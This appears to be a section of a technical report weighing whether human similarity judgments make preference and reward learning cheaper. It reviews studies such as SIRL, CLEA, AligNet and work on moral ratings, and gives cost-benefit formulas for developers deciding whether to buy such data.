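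Human labels are easiest to justify when the right answer depends on the user. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a language model given the relevant personal facts predicted people's clear preferences 60 percent of the time. It chose the personalised reply much more often than the users did. A reward model trained on the users' own choices reached 73 percent with fewer than 300 labels. The researchers first showed a language model small batches of the labelled comparisons and had it propose about a dozen features that might explain the choices, such as unwarranted assumptions about the user. They then used the same labels to set each feature's weight. Similarity judgments are also meant to identify features, so a buyer should compare them with this much cheaper method.

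AI answers save less money on similarity judgments of photographs than of long texts, because human answers about photographs are already cheap. Using a model for most of a 1,000-item map would reduce the number of human answers needed from 330,000 to about 20,200 and save roughly $5,400. At $60 an hour, 90 extra hours of staff time to calibrate and check the model would use up that saving. For long texts, where a map built from human answers might cost $1.1 million, the same method would be well worth trying.

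### Written principles

Developers also state directly what they want from their models. Anthropic trains its general-access Claude models with *Claude's new constitution*, published in January 2026. The document replaced a list of separate principles with explanations of why a model should act in certain ways, and kept firm rules for some high-stakes cases. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values that include honesty and care. It removed much of the detailed guidance on style because more capable models need judgment in situations the instructions don't cover.

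A document like this can cover honesty or harm in a few pages and apply to replies nobody has seen yet. A developer who wants a model to treat white lies differently from fraud can write that in the document instead of collecting thousands of comparisons from which the model might infer it. Human data is therefore worth buying only for what the document leaves out or gets wrong, such as how different groups understand a word like "harm", or preferences users can't explain.

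Checking whether the model follows the document also requires people. In *Lecture 8*, part of a course based on his book, Lambert points out that outsiders can rarely trace the path from a written specification to the training data and the model's behaviour. A modest check could ask five people to judge each of 1,000 pairs of replies and compare their choices with the AI judge's. At $1.30 a label, this would cost $6,500 in wages, about one percent of Lambert's example contract.

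## Whether similarity data helps a system learn what people want

A document of principles can't tell a home robot how high a particular owner wants a mug carried, so developers still have to learn some preferences from the people who hold them. The argument for collecting similarity judgments first is that they could make those preferences cheaper to learn. It has four steps:

1. A system can learn what people want only if it represents the features that matter to them.
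2. Preference labels can teach a system features that merely happen to go along with people's choices.
3. Similarity judgments show which features matter to people, whatever they want at the moment.
4. A system that has learned these features therefore needs fewer preference labels for each new person or task.

Researchers have good evidence that features matter and that preference labels can mislead. They have much less evidence that similarity judgments solve the problem, and most of it comes from small experiments with robots.

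### Concepts come before values

The first step follows from the claim in the first section that a system must share people's concepts before it can share their values. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) make the general case in *Concept Alignment*, drawing on philosophy, cognitive science and deep learning. In a 2023 paper, they work out what can go wrong in inverse reinforcement learning, where a system infers the rewards that would explain a person's behaviour. The usual methods assume that the person sees the situation as the system does.

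Suppose Alice wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only by walking through an unlocked building. She doesn't know the building is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. A system that assumes she knows will conclude that she prefers the restaurant.

Rane and colleagues give a limit on how much reward this kind of mistake can cost:

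loss ≤ γRD / (1 − γ)²

R is the largest reward available in one step, and γ is how much a reward counts compared with the same reward one step earlier. D measures how far the person's beliefs about the results of an action differ from the truth. If Alice is wrong by five percentage points about how often a door is locked, D is 0.1. With R equal to 1 and γ equal to 0.9, the loss could be as high as 9 out of a best possible total of 10, though a typical loss could be far smaller.

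They also simulated people walking through mazes, some of whom didn't know that certain blocks had shortcuts. One program inferred only the person's rewards, while another also inferred whether the person knew about the shortcuts. The two programs did about equally well when the person knew. When the person didn't know and could reach their favourite goal in only one of three mazes, the first program confidently picked the wrong goal and the second picked the right one. Of 100 human participants who watched the same paths, 70 percent got this case right, compared with 98 or 99 percent for the easier cases.

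The researchers already knew which concept was missing and built it into the better program. In a real application, someone would first have to find it. Similarity judgments might help, since a person who ignores shortcuts should rate mazes with and without them as similar. The study used only demonstrations, so it did not test this.

A more basic objection is that today's models may already have most of the concepts they need. *Cat, Rat, Meow* reports that the internal representations of even small language models match human judgments of word similarity well, and that size isn't the main reason some models match better than others. When prompted for answers instead, only the largest models matched people as well as the internal representations did. For everyday words, then, a small model's remaining problem may be using its concepts rather than acquiring them.

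### Features that merely go along with the choice

As in the first section's example, a robot may learn that a person prefers paths that start on the left when the person actually prefers low paths. It may also learn a mixture of the two, and score a low path from the right the same as a high path from the left. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this reward confusion and compares it to a known failure in the video game CoinRun, where the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, so an agent can learn to run to the right instead of to get the coin.

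Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied the problem systematically in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They found that irrelevant features, labelling mistakes and an incomplete view of the situation all made it worse. Training a robot on the faulty reward added to the damage, because the robot moved towards behaviour that was unlike the labelled examples and had a high predicted reward but a low true reward.

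Similarity judgments can have the same problem. If every low path in the similarity questions starts on the left, it is impossible to tell from people's answers whether they are comparing height or starting side, so both kinds of question need varied examples. The advantage of a similarity judgment is that it can reflect several features at once, including some that don't affect what the person currently wants.

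Better preference questions may also solve much of the problem. The usual adaptive method chooses questions that reveal as much as possible about every number in the reward model. In *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) point out that this wastes questions, because many different rewards lead to the same behaviour. Their method chooses questions only to determine the behaviour, such as how the reward would rank a set of options. It did better than the usual method in a synthetic task, an assistive-robot task where conditions changed after training, and a language task with real data. *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (2024) uses preference labels to correct a robot's visual representation, which is what similarity judgments are meant to do. A fair test of similarity data should therefore compare it with well-chosen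 preference labels rather than random ones.

### How far similarity is independent of the goal

Bobu and colleagues reason that two behaviours are similar when all the features that matter are similar, and different when even one differs. If a robot's owner doesn't care today how close it moves to a laptop, their preference labels will contain no information about that distance. The owner may still notice it when judging similarity, because it has mattered on other days.

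Similarity questions work only if people have a range of tasks in mind. Bobu and colleagues accept that the questions suit people who already know their robot and have used it in different situations. Someone who has never owned a robot may judge by whatever stands out on the screen. As earlier sections showed, answers also change with context, and people have to weigh features against each other when no two paths match on all of them.

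If similarity judgments leave out something people care about, the gap can be hard to repair. Suppose people judge silent animations of a robot arm, so nobody considers how loud it is. Training on their answers gives quiet and noisy paths similar representations if they look alike. If the developer then fixes the representation and trains only the reward on top of it, the system won't learn that an owner prefers quiet paths, however many preference labels the owner supplies. A reward model that learns from the full sensor data could eventually learn this. Developers can guard against the problem by letting the representation change again during preference learning, but in Bobu's simulations SIRL worked better with its representation fixed.

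### The direct comparison in simulation

Bobu and colleagues tested the argument as a whole by spending equal numbers of questions on similarity and on preference. Their method, SIRL, trains a neural network to turn each path into six numbers. If a person pairs paths A and B and leaves out C, the penalty is

max(0, d(A, B) − d(A, C) + α) + max(0, d(A, B) − d(B, C) + α)

where d is the squared distance and α is a fixed margin. With α equal to 1, this is the penalty of generalised non-metric scaling, applied to both triplets in the answer. The difference is that the network calculates each position from the path, so it can place a path that nobody has judged. A second network then learns one person's rewards from the six numbers, using preference labels and the Bradley-Terry model.

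In the easier of two simulated tasks, a robot crossed a five-by-five grid containing two obstacles and a laptop. The four features that mattered were the distance to each of the three objects and the angle of the cup at the end. In the harder task, a robot arm moved over a table, and each path consisted of 2,037 numbers. The features that mattered were height above the table, whether the arm kept its load upright, and the distances from a laptop and a person.

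SIRL received between 100 and 1,000 similarity answers. The competing methods received the same number of preference labels, either from one simulated person who cared equally about all four features or from 10 or 50 people with different preferences. Two other methods used no human answers. These were a variational autoencoder, which learns to compress paths and rebuild them, and an untrained network with random weights.

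The researchers then checked how well a simple linear formula could recover the four true features from each network's output. They also trained reward models for 20 new simulated people, using 10 to 190 preference labels per person, and tested the models on further choices.

On the grid, SIRL recovered the features better than every other method, and a small number of similarity answers was enough. It needed more answers on the robot arm. With 100, it predicted preferences no better than the random network, or no better than the autoencoder alone when it started from the autoencoder. It began to lead with more answers, and at 1,000 it outperformed all the alternatives in both tasks, on features and on preferences.

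The random network often did better than networks trained on preference labels. Bobu and colleagues suggest that those labels taught the networks features that correlated with the training choices without causing them, which gave the networks a worse starting point than no training. Spreading the labels over more people didn't reliably help, because each person then supplied fewer of them. On the grid, the network trained on labels from 50 people recovered the features less well than the random one.

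The simulation's setup favoured similarity data because the simulated people answered the similarity questions by comparing all four features that defined the rewards, and only those, without making mistakes. The simulation therefore shows that SIRL can extract the right features from answers that contain them, but not that real people's answers contain them.

Budgets with equal numbers of answers can also differ in cost. A similarity question shows three paths and a preference question shows two, so if price is proportional to viewing time, 1,000 similarity answers cost as much as 1,500 preference labels. The experiment also never spent the whole budget on labels from the person whose preferences the robot had to learn. For a robot with one owner and one task, 1,000 labels from that owner would be the obvious alternative.

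### Ten people and a robot arm

Bobu and colleagues then asked 10 people, aged 20 to 28 and mostly with a technical background, to judge paths of the simulated arm. The researchers removed two of the four features and told participants about the other two, height above the table and distance from the laptop. Each person answered 100 similarity questions, and SIRL learned one shared representation from all 1,000 answers.

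Each participant then received a preference to act on. For example, smoke in the kitchen and an empty mug meant the robot should stay far from the table and close to the laptop. Everyone answered 100 preference questions. The researchers used 70 of each person's answers to train a reward model and 30 to test it.

SIRL's representation predicted the two features about twice as well as a random network's and led to better predictions of people's choices. It helped almost as much when the researchers left out a person's own similarity answers and used only those of the other nine. This is the most encouraging result for a buyer, because it means one group's answers can help predict the choices of people who never gave any.

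The improvement was statistically significant but much smaller than in the simulations. The researchers partly blame the interface, since some participants judged the same paths differently depending on the angle of view.

The random network was the only comparison, so the study can't show that similarity questions work better with real people than preference questions do. The researchers chose it because it had done best among the realistic alternatives in simulation, but the methods trained on preferences might have ranked differently with human answers. A more serious limitation is that the researchers named the features in advance. This told participants what to compare, and a developer who can name the features could simply program the robot to measure them. The study did not test the hard case, where nobody has listed the features.

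### Finding features in other ways

More recent work looks for ways to get the same information with less effort from people. Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025) object in *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* that answering similarity questions is a chore that doesn't help people with what they came to do. Their method, CLEA, learns from people as they customise a robot.

Twenty-five people designed signals for Kuri, a small wheeled robot that looks for lost items. They chose videos, sounds and head movements to show, for example, that the robot was searching. They could browse up to 100 options at a time and try out any that looked interesting. CLEA treats two options a person tried as more similar to each other than to one the person ignored, and two ignored options as more similar to each other than to one the person tried. It then uses the same kind of penalty as SIRL.

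The 25 participants tried an average of 73 options each, at about nine seconds per option, which produced about 1,800 exploratory choices in total. Choosing a favourite from three options, which the interface also offered, took 27 seconds. Each participant received $20 for the session.

To test the features, the researchers had another 42 people rank signals. With a simple linear reward model, features learned with CLEA, alone or combined with an autoencoder, came first in 13 of 15 comparisons. The alternatives included features from large pretrained video and sound models, so general-purpose features did not capture everything relevant to this task. With a more flexible reward model, CLEA combined with an autoencoder was best for videos and sounds, but a random network did equally well for head movements.

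The similarity information in CLEA is indirect. A person may try one sound because it is cheerful and another because it is short, and the method will still represent the two as similar. People who already know what they want from a robot may also explore very little. Dennler and colleagues did not compare CLEA with SIRL, so it isn't clear how much accuracy a developer loses by using the cheaper data.

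Developers can also ask about features directly. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024), people say which features of two examples they prefer and describe the examples in words, and the method treats what they choose to mention as evidence of what matters. This can reduce the number of examples needed to learn an accurate reward, but the system must connect a person's words to the right features. Part of the method also creates extra training examples by swapping features that don't matter, which is easy with a few listed properties but hard with text, where changing the tone of a reply may also change its meaning.

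### Training vision models on human similarity

The largest test of training on similarity judgments comes from computer vision. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, used the THINGS answers to adjust several existing models. Their method, AligNet, avoids collecting new judgments for every photograph by training a teacher model first:

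1. Fit VICE to the THINGS answers to estimate how likely people are to give each possible answer to a question.
2. Reweight an existing vision model's representations so that it predicts those probabilities, with a penalty for changing the representations too much. This is the teacher.
3. Sort the photographs in ImageNet into 500 clusters, using the teacher's representations.
4. Generate 10 million odd-one-out questions, each with two photographs from one cluster and one from another, and record the teacher's probabilities for the three answers.
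5. Train other models, the students, to give similar probabilities.

The teacher model matched 61.7 percent of human answers to new THINGS questions, about 85 percent of the way from guessing to the noise ceiling of 66.7 percent. Generating more than 10 million questions did not improve the student models further.

To test the student models, the researchers collected new odd-one-out answers at three levels of abstraction. The table shows the range across models before and after training, and how well people agree with one another.

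| Photographs in the question | Before | After | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| From broadly different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| From within one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| On either side of a class boundary | 70–94% | Up to 93% | 89% |

The models can score higher than people because the test compares answers with the majority answer, and individual people often disagree with the majority. Training helped most with broad distinctions. Before training, one model placed lizards near some plants and fruits that had similar colours, textures or backgrounds; afterwards, it placed them near other animals. The models also became less certain on questions that people took longer to answer, which suggests that they had learned something about difficulty as well as the most common answer.

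The students improved at other tasks too. With one labelled photograph per class, they classified new photographs better in 32 of 40 tests. They also improved on tests whose photographs came from different subgroups of a category than the training photographs. Their accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on a collection of natural photographs that models tend to misclassify.

These gains support part of the argument about preferences. If human similarity judgments help a model learn a new category from one example, they might also help a reward model learn a new preference from a few labels. But learning a preference differs from learning a category, and a model can group lizards with other animals without any information about who would like one as a pet. The tests covered similarity and classification. A reward model would need features such as risk, effort or politeness, which odd-one-out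 questions about photographs of objects rarely bring out.

Muttenthaler and colleagues also point out that AligNet ignores context and differences between people, and that copying human judgment means copying its flaws. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* reports that allowing for context improved several models, including three trained with AligNet.

### Moral judgments and language models

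*Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) came closer to testing values. The researchers wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office, and asked people to rate each action's morality from 0 to 100. They also collected human judgments of how similar the actions were, and similarity scores from 16 embedding models and several versions of GPT.

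A simple learning program then chose actions one at a time and received a reward based on the human moral rating. It had no knowledge of the actions apart from one model's table of similarities, which it used to predict the reward for an action from the rewards for similar ones. In the simplest version, the program has seen two actions with scores y₁ and y₂, and a new action is equally similar to both. The prediction is

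c(y₁ + y₂) / (1 + k)

where c is the new action's similarity to each known action and k is the similarity of the known actions to each other. Suppose shoplifting scores −2 and pickpocketing scores −3 on a scale from −3 to 3, and the new action is burglary. If c and k are both 0.5, the program predicts −1.67 for burglary and will probably avoid it. If the model sees little connection and gives c a value of 0.1, the prediction is only −0.33, so the program is more likely to try burglary and find out.

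Programs that used more human-like similarities got higher moral scores and chose fewer immoral actions, both among the 25 actions they were trained on and among 25 new ones. The researchers repeated the test with ten kinds of rating, including honesty and fairness, and found the same pattern for all but one. When the ratings measured how difficult an action was, more human-like similarities did not significantly help with new actions.

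A correlation across models could have other causes, since a better model may be better at everything. Wynn and colleagues therefore also moved each model's similarity table gradually towards the human one, and performance improved for every model. As a control, they rewarded the program for the number of characters in the description, and human similarities were not the best choice for that task.

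These results don't show that similarity judgments are free of values. People asked how alike two actions are may well think about how wrong each one is, in which case the similarity table already contains some of the moral information the system is meant to learn. The table in the study's early simulations did contain this information, because the researchers calculated the perfect similarity table from the moral scores.

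The human table also took a lot of work compared with the ratings it replaced. Fifty actions form 1,225 pairs, so if each pair needed 20 ratings, the table would take 24,500 answers. Twenty people could rate all 50 actions on all ten scales with 10,000. Similarity data would reduce the work only with more scales, with many people whose values differ, or with a model that could extend the similarities to new actions.

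Wynn and colleagues also tested nine language models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3. Each model received a list of earlier actions with their rewards and picked the next action from ten options. Models with more human-like similarities did slightly better, but the correlations were very weak, at 0.10 with the average reward and −0.16 with the number of immoral actions. The models had already had extensive training on human preferences, and most averaged less than one immoral action in a whole run, which left little room for improvement.

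A chatbot's ordinary training may itself make its representations more human-like. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* found that models trained to follow instructions group items of the same category more tightly and place different categories further apart. Training on pictures as well as text had no separate effect. If this training already brings a chatbot's concepts close to people's, a developer has less to gain from buying similarity judgments for it.

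E and colleagues used the THINGS answers to train a model that handles text and pictures, and its similarity judgments improved. An experiment that would be more useful to a chatbot developer remains to be done. It would compare two reward models on new users and topics, one trained on similarity judgments and then preference labels, the other trained only on preference labels, with the same total data cost for each.

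### When similarity data pays for itself

Similarity data is worth buying for its savings if it costs less than the preference labels it makes unnecessary:

N × q < U × s × p

N is the number of similarity answers and q is the price of each. U is the number of users or tasks that will share the resulting features, s is the number of preference labels saved per user or task, and p is the price of a label. If a robot has five owners and each wants it to do five different tasks, U is 25.

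Suppose 1,000 similarity answers save each user from giving 50 labels, and a similarity answer costs the same as a label. With U users, collecting the similarity data saves money if 50U > 1,000, so there must be more than 20 users. The table shows how the result changes with the assumptions.

| Assumption | Users or tasks needed |
|---|---|
| 50 labels saved, equal prices | More than 20 |
| 50 labels saved, similarity answers cost 1.5 times as much | More than 30 |
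| 10 labels saved, equal prices | More than 100 |
| 10 labels saved, similarity answers cost 1.5 times as much | More than 150 |

In the experiment with 10 people, if a similarity answer and a preference label cost the same, the similarity data would have cost more than it saved on those participants, even if it had replaced every label. The experiment used 1,000 similarity answers, while the reward models used 70 preference labels per person, or 700 in all. The data could save money overall only by reducing the labels needed for later users, so it matters that the representation also worked for people who had not contributed to it.

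For long chatbot replies, the threshold could be far higher. If a map of 1,000 replies takes 330,000 similarity answers, as the rule of thumb suggests, and each answer costs 1.5 times as much as a preference label, the map costs as much as 495,000 labels. If it saves 50 labels per user, it needs more than 9,900 users to save money overall. A large chatbot service has many times that number, but few of them would otherwise supply 50 labels, so the map would save fewer than 50 for most users. The replies would also have to stay relevant long enough to serve all those users.

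The least certain number is s, the number of labels that similarity data saves per user. Bobu and colleagues report how accurate reward models were with a given number of labels, but not how many labels similarity data saved. A developer can measure s in a pilot by counting the labels needed to reach a target accuracy with and without the similarity data. If a reward model needs 40 labels to reach 80 percent accuracy with similarity data and 90 without it, s is 50. If a similarity answer costs the same as a label, a developer who collects 1,000 answers and expects only 15 users would need an s of at least 67 to break even.

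Similarity data should be compared with the best available system that doesn't use it, one that chooses its preference questions well and learns from labels other users have already given. Suppose these pooled labels, which cost the developer nothing extra, already save each new user 40 labels, and adding similarity data raises the saving to 50. Similarity data then saves only 10 more labels per user, and the number of users needed rises from 20 to 100. Features learned from exploration, as in CLEA, lower that number, because data that people produce while customising their own robots costs almost nothing to collect.

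The rule counts only the labels saved, so it can undervalue features that make a system more reliable. If two reward models are equally accurate on familiar paths but one fails when the furniture is moved, the other may be worth paying for even if it saves no labels. To test for this, the pilot should include some situations unlike those in the training data, and the developer should decide beforehand how much it would pay to reduce failures in them.
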